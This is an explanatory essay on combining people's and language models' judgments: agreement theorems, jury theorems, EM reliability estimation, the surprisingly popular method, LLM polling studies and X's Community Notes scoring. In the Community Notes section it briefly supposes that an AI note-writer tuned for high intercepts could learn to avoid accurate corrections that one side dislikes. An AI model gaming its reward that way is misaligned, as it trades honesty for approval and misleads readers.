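If the right rule depends on people's evidence, perhaps they should share the evidence and do without a rule. A theorem suggests that sharing their opinions might be enough. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior (their probabilities before getting their separate evidence) and their posteriors for a claim (their probabilities afterwards) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

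Suppose two neighbours each start with a probability of 0.5 that the lead level is too high, and each privately uses a test kit that is right 80 per cent of the time. Both kits read high, so each neighbour moves to 0.8. When they share these probabilities, each can work out what the other's kit showed, and both move to about 0.94. If one kit had read low, both would have returned to 0.5.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the mother's posterior is 0.8, the plumber's is 0.3, and both are common knowledge. Their common knowledge leaves open a set of possible situations. The mother's possible evidence divides this set into groups, and her posterior is 0.8 in every group, so the claim's probability across the whole set is also 0.8. The same reasoning about the plumber gives 0.3. But they share one prior, which can't give the claim two probabilities across the same set.

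People can agree in this way and still miss something they could work out by pooling their observations. Suppose lead escapes only when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. A watchman sees one valve and a driver sees the other. Whatever they see, each assigns a probability of 0.5 to lead having escaped. Hearing the other's 0.5 tells neither of them anything new, so they agree on 0.5. If they told each other whether their valves were open, they would know whether lead had escaped.

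The common prior is the hardest assumption to defend. The mother may have been more suspicious of factories than the plumber before either had any evidence about this one, and there is no obvious way to tell who started in the right place. Aumann's proof also assumes that each person knows how the other reasons. So when people keep disagreeing after a long talk, the theorem doesn't show that one of them is irrational. A common prior also doesn't lead to one simple pooling rule in general. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe restrictive conditions under which people who share a prior and treat one another's opinions as evidence reach the same results as geometric pooling.

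### When people watch the same evidence

People with different priors may converge if they see enough of the same data. Suppose two residents start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the lead level is too high, and both follow daily readings from a kit that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each high reading multiplies their odds by four. Once the high readings outnumber the low ones by five, both residents are above 0.99 and less than one percentage point apart.

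David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Two people who watch the same endless stream of data will come to make nearly the same predictions about the rest of it, provided neither gives zero probability to anything that the other gives some chance. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition as agreement on what is possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* also describes a one-sided version. If only one person rules out things that the other allows, that person can still be certain that their predictions will merge. The other person can't be certain, because the data may turn out to be something that the first person ruled out.

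The theorem is about predictions of the data, which can merge even when people still disagree about the cause. If lead from the factory and lead from the pipes would always produce the same readings, the angler and the plumber could come to expect the same result every day without ever agreeing on the source.

People also need to know how to interpret what they see. Suppose two residents each think there is a 0.5 probability that the lead is above the limit, and a laboratory then reports every month that it is within the limit. An honest laboratory would always be right, while one bought by the factory would report this whatever the truth. One resident thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the factory has bought the laboratory, and the other thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. After the first report, their probabilities for an excess fall from 0.5 to about 0.01 and 0.33, and a thousand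 more identical reports don't change them.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008) proved in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how likely each signal is under each hypothesis can leave people in substantial disagreement after infinitely many signals. Such disagreement therefore does not require suspicion as deep as the second resident's.

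A simplified case shows how this can happen. The mother is almost certain that, if the lead is too high, a certain make of kit will read high 80 per cent of the time. The plumber is almost certain that it will do so 81 per cent of the time. In the long run, exactly 80 per cent of the readings are high. The mother concludes that the lead is too high. The plumber has to choose between two explanations that he had thought very unlikely. Either the lead is too high and the kits are slightly worse than he believed, or the lead is within the limit and the kits are badly faulty. Suppose he had thought the lead as likely to be too high as not, and had given the slight error a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the bad fault 9 in 10,000. He now gives a probability of only 0.1 that the lead is too high. If he had started with both error probabilities a thousand times smaller, he would still end at 0.1,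 because only their ratio matters.

The plumber's doubts are unusual, since most people would think a small error in a kit more likely than a gross one. If we reversed his two figures, he would end at 0.9, much closer to the mother. So lasting disagreement is possible but not inevitable. Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out conditions under which a little uncertainty does only a little harm.

Sharing evidence can replace a pooling rule when people agree closely enough on what is possible and how to read the evidence, and have time to wait for more of it. If any of these conditions fails, as when a town has to decide by next month, they still need a rule. More readings from the same kits wouldn't help the mother and the plumber, but they could test the kits on water with a known amount of lead added. Residents who distrust a laboratory could send it a sample of such water, though a dishonest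 laboratory might recognise the test.

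## Inferring the truth from patterns of agreement

A town can learn how far to trust each lead-testing kit by trying it on water with a known amount of lead. It could rate its residents the same way if it had questions whose answers it already knew. Without such questions, a statistician may still be able to estimate who is reliable from how often people agree with one another, and then use those estimates to judge which claims are true.

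### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of residents vote on whether the lead exceeds the limit, each with the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. If p is above 0.5, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows (McCoy and Prelec, 2017, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*).

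If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding more voters makes it even less likely to be right.

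Copying removes much of the gain. Suppose 21 of the 101 residents repeat whatever the local newspaper reports, and the newspaper is also right 60 per cent of the time, so each resident is as accurate as before. When the newspaper is right, the majority almost always is too. When it is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 residents are. On average 48 of them are right, and the chance of at least 51 is about 28 per cent. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.71.

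Adding residents makes this worse. If a fifth of a very large town copies the newspaper, then whenever the newspaper is wrong, only about 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the votes are correct, so the majority is wrong too. The majority's accuracy therefore falls towards 60 per cent, the newspaper's own accuracy. The same happens whenever more than one resident in six copies the newspaper.

### Weighing sources by their accuracy

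A majority vote also treats everyone as equally reliable. Suppose instead that we know each source's accuracy a, the probability that it is right about a claim, and that the sources' errors are independent. If we start with even odds that a claim is true, each source that accepts it multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), and each source that rejects it divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction, so each source has a weight of

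log(a / (1 − a)).

A source with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of log 9, or about 2.20. A source with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of about 0.41, and five of them have a combined weight of about 2.03. If one very good source accepts a claim and five mediocre ones reject it, we should side with the good one, since the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false, with a probability of 0.54. If a sixth mediocre source also rejected the claim, it would be more likely to be false.

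A source that guesses has an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because a source that is wrong nine times out of ten is as useful as one that is right nine times out of ten, if we know which is which.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

It may seem impossible to find out how accurate people are without knowing any answers. With three independent sources, though, their rates of agreement are nearly enough. For any two of them, the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

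(2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1).

For example, two sources with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time. They disagree 26 per cent of the time, and the difference between these rates is 0.48, or 0.8 × 0.6. If a third source has an accuracy of 0.7, the differences for the other two pairs are 0.32 and 0.24.

These three differences alone are enough to narrow the first source's accuracy, a₁, to two values. Multiplying the two differences that involve the first source and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which equals (2a₁ − 1)². So 2a₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1.

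In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a more general method for patients' records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available. In the version for yes-or-no claims, each claim has a latent truth, and each source has two reliabilities: the chance that it accepts a true claim and the chance that it rejects a false one. A resident who calls every well contaminated would have reliabilities of 1 for contaminated wells and 0 for clean ones.

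If we knew which claims were true, we could count each source's mistakes, and if we knew the reliabilities, we could calculate how likely each claim was to be true. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

1. Give each claim a starting probability, such as the share of sources that accept it.
2. Estimate each source's reliabilities as if these probabilities were correct. A claim with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true claim and 0.3 of a false one.
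3. Use the reliabilities to recalculate the probability of each claim.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers barely change.

Statisticians call this the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Each round produces estimates that make the observed reports at least as probable as the previous estimates did. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure", but it can settle on estimates that are better than any nearby ones without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting point.

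Suppose five residents each judge whether ten wells contain too much lead, and for simplicity each has a single accuracy. On nine wells, a teacher and a nurse both side with the majority. On the tenth, they say there is too much lead, and the other three residents say there isn't. Those three each agree with the majority on six of the ten wells. If we start by trusting the majority, the teacher and the nurse each have an accuracy of 0.9 and the others 0.6. On the tenth well, the teacher and the nurse then have a combined weight of 4.4, against 1.2 for the other three, and the probability that the well contains too much lead is 0.96. In the next round, the teacher's and the nurse's accuracies rise above 0.98 and the others' fall to about 0.5, so the other three have almost no weight.

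This is the right result if the teacher and the nurse are careful observers. But if they used kits from the same faulty batch, they would agree just as often, and the calculation would count their shared error as skill. Weighting can then be less accurate than a plain majority vote.

Computer scientists use similar methods, known as truth discovery, when websites disagree about facts such as the details of a book. In a simple version, each claim's score is the sum of the scores of the sites that make it, and each site's score depends on the scores of its claims. Repeating the calculation raises the scores of sites whose claims have wide support. The highest-scoring claims are often right, but a score of 6 has no clear meaning, so later versions use probabilities and treat the truth as a latent variable, much as Dawid and Skene did.

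### Exchanging true and false

The square root could have been either 0.8 or −0.8 because of a symmetry that no amount of data can remove. If we take any set of estimates, swap the labels "true" and "false" on every claim, and replace each accuracy a with 1 − a, the reports are exactly as probable as before.

To prove this, consider a source that accepts a true claim, which has probability a. After the exchange, the claim is false and the source's accuracy is 1 − a. A source accepts a false claim when it makes a mistake, which now has probability 1 − (1 − a) = a. If the source rejected the true claim, the probability was 1 − a. After the exchange, it has correctly rejected a false claim, and the probability is again 1 − a. Claims that were originally false work the same way. Because the errors are independent, the probability of all the reports is the product of these individual probabilities,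 and none of them has changed. (If the model also estimates what share of claims are true, that share q becomes 1 − q.)

An account in which three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fits their reports exactly as well as one in which the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and every verdict is reversed. To choose between them, statisticians assume that most sources are better than chance, often by starting the algorithm from the majority vote. This assumption is usually sensible, but the reports can't confirm it. More generally, reports can't reveal a bias that every source shares.

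McCoy and Prelec describe a case where the majority is wrong on every question and a few people are right on all of them. A model that allows people to be worse than chance may classify those few as reliably wrong and select the majority's answers. McCoy and Prelec therefore assume in their own model that no one is worse than chance, so it may select the minority's answers if other evidence supports them.

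An anchor can also break the symmetry. The two accounts disagree about every well, so a laboratory test of one well with high-confidence estimates would normally be enough to choose between them.

### A test with 1,200 claims

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested this with real people in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*. They asked 376 American volunteers to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s. Participants had twenty seconds per claim to mark the probability that it was true, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers knew the answers, so they could check the results of every method of combining the ratings.

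| Method | Ratings per claim | Correct verdicts | Known answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 1 | 62% | none |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | almost 70% | none |
| Average of the probabilities | 100 | 75% | none |
| Average of the log odds | 50 or more | 77% | none |
| The same, corrected for each person's record | 50 or more | 82% | 600 |
| EM with a model of each person | 50 or more | 83% | none |

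The EM method resembled Dawid and Skene's, but it used the full probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. It estimated how often each person gave ratings in each of five ranges when a claim was true and when it was false. It performed as well as the method that had 600 known answers to learn from, which is evidence that patterns of agreement can reveal who is reliable.

The majority vote did much worse than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. If 101 independent people were each right 62 per cent of the time on every claim, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Real claims vary in difficulty, and people share misconceptions about the hard ones, so extra votes stop helping.

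Because the ratings weren't independent, adding up everyone's log odds, a form of multiplicative pooling, produced probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. The EM method was overconfident for the same reason. Averaging the log odds, or geometric pooling, produced underconfident probabilities. Stinson and colleagues corrected these errors using a small set of claims with known answers. So a method that can estimate which claims are true without known answers may still need some to calibrate its confidence.

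The algorithm never saw the answers, but participants in six of the seven versions of the experiment learned afterwards which claims were true. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the versions, so this probably made little difference. The participants also had no reason to deceive anyone. A factory manager could answer honestly about a hundred harmless matters to earn a high weight, then lie about the tanks. Stinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with such liars, or with people who are reliable on only some topics.

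### The surprisingly popular answer

A model of this kind also needs many claims from the same people. If residents answer only one question, about the source of the lead, there is no record from which to estimate their reliability. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that works on one question. Each person answers it and also predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

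Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many people to get it wrong. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a large share of yes votes. The actual share is smaller, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

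Prelec and colleagues proved that people's votes and confidence alone can't guarantee the right answer, even with an unlimited number of perfect reasoners. They compared the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, in a simplified model where everyone updates their beliefs correctly.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
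| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, so any rule that uses only those must give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. The predictions differ because people know different things about the two cities. In the model, 20 people in 21 would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three would still do so if it weren't. For Columbia, two in three would vote yes if it were the capital, and one in six if it weren't. The theorem extends this to any votes and confidences people might report. Whichever answer we pick, we can describe a situation in which that answer is correct and ideal reasoners would report those same votes and confidences.

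Predictions help because they contain information about what would have happened if the other answer had been true. Suppose a share y₁ of people would vote yes if the answer were yes, and a smaller share y₀ would do so if it were no. Everyone knows both shares but not which situation they are in. A person who thinks that "yes" has a probability c of being correct then predicts a yes share of

c × y₁ + (1 − c) × y₀.

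This lies between y₀ and y₁, and so does the average of everyone's predictions. The actual share is y₁ if the answer is yes, which is higher than predicted, and y₀ if the answer is no, which is lower. So the correct answer always gets a larger share than people predict on average, unless everyone is already certain of it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups of students judged statements about American state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists decided whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students guessed whether artworks cost more than $30,000. Overall the method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48 per cent on the state capitals but only 14 per cent on the trivia questions, where people mostly predicted that votes would split nearly evenly, so their predictions gave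 the method little information.

The artworks show how a majority can be less accurate than its members. Most people know that expensive art is rare, so they lean towards the lower price when unsure. A vote counts this shared belief once for each voter. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was expensive, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect classified a work as expensive once about a quarter of the voters did.

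McCoy and Prelec later built the same idea into a statistical model that estimates how likely people are to give each answer in each possible situation. When they removed the predictions and used only the votes, the model's results were almost identical to a majority vote, so the predictions seem to be what lets it overrule the majority.

### Where surprise misleads

The results were weaker for events that hadn't happened yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students to predict 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular method was right 51.4 per cent of the time and the majority vote 53.9 per cent. Among students who had scored well on a football quiz, the surprisingly popular method did slightly better than the majority vote, at 60.2 per cent against 59.0.

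The same pattern appeared in predictions of 110 races in the 2018 American elections. Among people who did well on a test of political knowledge, the method was right in 82.7 per cent of races, against 79.6 for the majority. Among people who rated themselves as extremely knowledgeable, it was right in 71.8 per cent, against 77.3 for the majority. For 465 basketball games, predicted mostly by keen fans, the method was right in 67.3 per cent and the majority in 65.9. Where the method beat the majority, it got only a few more races or games right, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three studies. Knowledgeable people may help, but even they can't identify the winner of a game if nobody has good evidence about it.

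The method also requires people to understand how others are likely to vote. Suppose a fifth of a town's residents believe that the lead comes from a secret army dump, and predict that 20 per cent of people share their theory. Everyone else has barely heard of it and predicts 2 per cent. The average prediction is 5.6 per cent, and because the actual share is higher, the method selects the army dump. A small group of real experts could produce the same numbers. The proof excludes the army dump example by assuming that everybody knows how popular the theory would be if it were false, but residents who have barely heard of it don't know that.

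People can also apply the method to questions such as whether a painting is good or a factory ought to close, because nobody has to check the answer. But the proof requires people to vote for an answer more often when it is true. If nothing makes one answer true, a surprising number of votes shows only that people misjudged one another's opinions. If people share a standard, the method may recover what that standard implies, but it doesn't show whether the standard is right.

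### Polling language models

Developers can easily ask a language model the same question many times, or ask several models. If the errors in the answers were independent, Condorcet's theorem would make this a simple way to get closer to the truth. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on five openly available models from three families. They asked each model every yes-or-no question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question, and compared five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting, weighting by the models' stated confidence, and the surprisingly popular method.

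None of the five methods consistently beat a single answer. On 100 factual questions, letting one model vote among its own answers raised its accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent, while a larger model from the same family stayed at 80. On questions about whether everyday scenarios made sense, voting lowered the first model's accuracy from 62.5 to 39 per cent. This can happen when a model is nearly always right about some questions and right slightly less than half the time about many others, because voting then gets the second group wrong. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as tossing a coin.

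The most striking results came from 35 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Individual models were right only 10 to 28 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing, probably in part because the exam's makers had discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time, which illustrates the symmetry between true and false. Someone who knew that the models were worse than chance could have reversed their answers, but the votes alone didn't show when to do so. On the other sets of questions, the reversed method did no better than chance.

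Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors. On a standard set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong about the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. Raising the randomness of the models' output didn't help much, changing a model's most common answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

Models might make the same mistakes because they learned the same false facts. To test this, the researchers generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had models answer each one with A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, so learned facts could not explain any agreement. Yet some pairs agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If models used all four letters equally often, a score of 0.35 would mean they gave the same answer about 51 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent.

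The scale already corrects for each model's overall tendency to choose certain letters, so the models must have responded to the individual strings in similar ways. This is good evidence that models can agree even when there is no truth to agree about. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to built-in tendencies that the models share. But the experiment can't show whether those tendencies come from similar designs or from similar training text, which could teach models the same habits as well as the same facts. It also doesn't show how much of the models' agreement on real questions comes from these tendencies.

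The researchers go further and argue that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably improve truthfulness. That is clearly right when every model gives the same answer, because such a rule cannot then distinguish a shared mistake from the truth. But the claim seems too strong in general, since Stinson's volunteers also had correlated errors and combining their ratings still raised accuracy from 62 to 83 per cent. None of the five rules that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried learns each model's reliability across many questions, as Dawid and Skene's method does. That might have helped on the everyday scenarios, where one model was right 76 per cent of the time and another 52 per cent. On the hardest questions, where all five models did worse than chance, it would probably have reinforced their mistakes.

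The study covered only yes-or-no questions, in fairly small sets, and stronger models now exist. But better models may not solve the problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and others, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Denisov-Blanch's team expects polling to work better if developers train models on separate data, let them look things up, or train a checker on claims with known answers. The team also suggests, but didn't test, treating a model's prediction that others will agree as a warning of a possible shared mistake, so that a system looks up the answer or passes the question to a person.

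## Looking for agreement between opposed groups

When people or language models share a bias, their agreement may result only from that bias. Some designers therefore look for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. If residents who want a factory closed and residents who want it kept open both accept a claim about the river, loyalty to one side can't explain why both groups accept it. The social network X uses bridging to decide which corrections to publish, and governments and researchers have used it to look for policies that opposed groups can accept.

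### How Community Notes scores a note

X launched its programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch and now calls it Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X published the notes with the highest average, the larger political side could publish whatever it liked. Instead, its algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

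predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept i_u measures how generous rater u is. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n are positions on a line. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept i_n measures the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. X mainly uses this number to decide whether to publish a note.

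Suppose the mean is 0.5 and both rater intercepts are zero. A mother who wants the factory closed has a factor of +1, and a welder who works there has a factor of −1. If both find a note helpful, then

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1,

so the note's intercept is 0.5 and its factor is 0. If only the mother finds it helpful, the second equation equals 0 instead of 1. The intercept is then 0 and the factor is 0.5.

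If nine people who share the mother's position and her opinion of the note replace her, ninety per cent of the ratings are "helpful", but the equations don't change, so the intercept is still 0. In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.5, and each side counts equally however many people it has.

X labels a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between need more ratings. In the simplified case, a note reaches 0.40 only if approval averages 90 per cent across the two sides, for example if everyone on one side and four in five on the other find it helpful.

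No one labels the raters by side. The algorithm adjusts all the intercepts and factors together to fit the ratings, with a penalty on large values (regularisation). The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. If only the mother's side has rated a note and everyone likes it, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.5 would explain those ratings, but the penalty is smallest when the factor is about 0.4 and the intercept is about 0.08. A thousand more favourable ratings from people with the same position would barely change these values, so the note's intercept can't reach 0.40 until people elsewhere on the line rate it.

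The full system also includes models for particular topics and groups of raters, a rule that a note's factor must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and several filters (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*). According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly.

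### What X publishes

X never publishes most Community Notes. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed the 1.9 million notes that volunteers had written by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X published 11.97 per cent and labelled 2.81 per cent unhelpful. The other 85 per cent never got enough ratings from people with different viewpoints to reach a verdict. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar publication rate of 10.85 per cent in data from June 2026, after leaving out notes with very few ratings.

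Agreement also takes time. Half of the notes that X published in early 2025 appeared more than about 15 hours after the original post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which posts received about 50 per cent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. Many notes therefore arrive after much of the reposting has happened.

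Notes about divisive subjects do worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X published 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. The formula would produce a gap even if the election notes were equally good, because a note that one side dislikes gets a lower intercept. Volunteers may also write worse notes about elections, since people eager to damage an opponent may be careless.

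Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research that found high agreement between the notes X publishes and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (2026) used a weaker standard, the verdicts of X's chatbot Grok, but covered many posts that never received a visible note. It examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Volunteers had written notes flagging 25.4 per cent of the posts that Grok judged false, and X displayed a note on 27.5 per cent of those, so about 7 per cent of the "false" posts carried a visible flag. For posts that Grok judged true, the figure was about 1.6 per cent. Over a third of the notes displayed on "true" posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Visible notes are more common on posts that Grok judged false, but they are rare in both groups. Grok can be mistaken, so these figures don't measure the notes' accuracy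 directly.

Some of the notes' accuracy may come from professional fact-checkers. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), at least 5 per cent of English-language notes linked to one, including 7 per cent of notes rated helpful and 1 per cent of those rated unhelpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X published 21.3 per cent of the American notes that contained such links. These links give volunteers something to rely on besides their own opinions. The figures probably understate how much notes depend on fact-checkers, because a note can link to a newspaper that relied on one.

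Since late 2025, AI accounts have also written notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts and studied their notes from September 2025 to March 2026. People still rate these notes, and the same algorithm decides whether they appear. X also lets volunteers request an AI draft and improve it together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) measures the quality of these drafts by their note intercepts, as X does. AI may get notes written sooner, but they still have to wait for opposed raters. Tuning an AI writer to earn high intercepts also teaches it what both sides will accept, and it could learn to avoid accurate corrections that one side dislikes.

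### Which division counts

The line on which the algorithm places people comes from their own ratings, so it reflects whatever divides them most, which in the United States is mainly politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 94.6 per cent of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors on the other. They separately estimated users' politics from the politicians those users followed, and found that X's line matched the main political divide fairly well in all 13 countries studied. In Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

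This is good evidence that the algorithm finds a real division. But one line can represent only one division, and people may disagree in several ways. Two residents may vote for the same party while one trusts the health authority and the other suspects it of hiding the lead.

To test whether a second line would help, Andreou and Sirivianos hid some ratings and predicted them from the rest. Without any line, the typical error was 0.377 on the scale from 0 to 1. One line reduced it to 0.309 and a second to 0.290, but a third reduced it only to 0.289. The second line also improved predictions for notes about Covid and Ukraine when the researchers had learned raters' positions from other topics, so it reflects something about the raters that carries over between subjects. They interpret it as trust in institutions, but they did not measure trust directly, and part of the difference between raters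 may be regional.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also barely divided people on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Adding a second line to the model wouldn't by itself get the most divisive notes on that line published, because their intercepts are low in that model too, and some may be less helpful. X would also have to decide which kinds of disagreement a note must overcome. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

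The raters aren't a random sample, either. The most active 1 per cent supplied 23.1 per cent of all ratings in Andreou and Sirivianos's data. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that very active contributors were substantially more polarised than the rest. A determined group can also change the result. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to give an unhelpful rating to a note refuting one of its claims. The note became visible about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests the campaign worked, though it doesn't show how many subscribers took part.

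X may also encourage people to agree. In September 2022 it began scoring volunteers by whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on each note, and it required a minimum score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

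The researchers think that raters in the minority had begun to rate as they expected the majority to. If so, agreement between opposed groups would be less trustworthy, since one group may only be predicting the other's ratings. But Elon Musk bought the company that October, and many things about the site changed. The shift was larger among people who had been rating before the change than among newcomers, which supports the researchers' explanation without ruling out others. They propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority.

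### Polis

Community Notes deals with corrections to particular posts, while Polis, an online tool that Taiwan's government has used, gathers opinions on a public question. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, but cannot reply to them. The software uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes differ most, and groups people who vote alike. It then highlights statements that appeal to several groups.

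One of its scores multiplies together the share of each group that accepts a statement, so, as in Community Notes, the larger group can't produce a high score on its own. Suppose 900 residents form one group and 100 form another. If 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one accept a statement, 86.5 per cent of residents accept it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement that 70 per cent of each group accepts scores 0.49.

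Audrey Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes how Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether and how to allow Uber. Tang, who later became the country's first digital minister, reports that three weeks of discussion produced a set of ideas that left everybody slightly happier and nobody very unhappy, and that these principles became law. This is an advocate's account of one success, and it doesn't compare the result with what ordinary consultation would have achieved. But it suggests that people who appear to disagree about everything may agree on more than they realise.

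Polis can only find agreement on statements that someone has already written. If every resident proposes either closing the factory or leaving it alone, voting won't produce a plan to filter its waste.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that writes such statements itself. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people reach mutual understanding through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

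1. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second language model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system returns one or more of the best drafts. In the experiments, the participants then ranked several drafts themselves to choose a winner.
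5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and that statement to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those.
6. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

This took about 15 minutes for one question. The researchers had trained the first model on highly rated statements from earlier rounds and the second on participants' rankings from those rounds.

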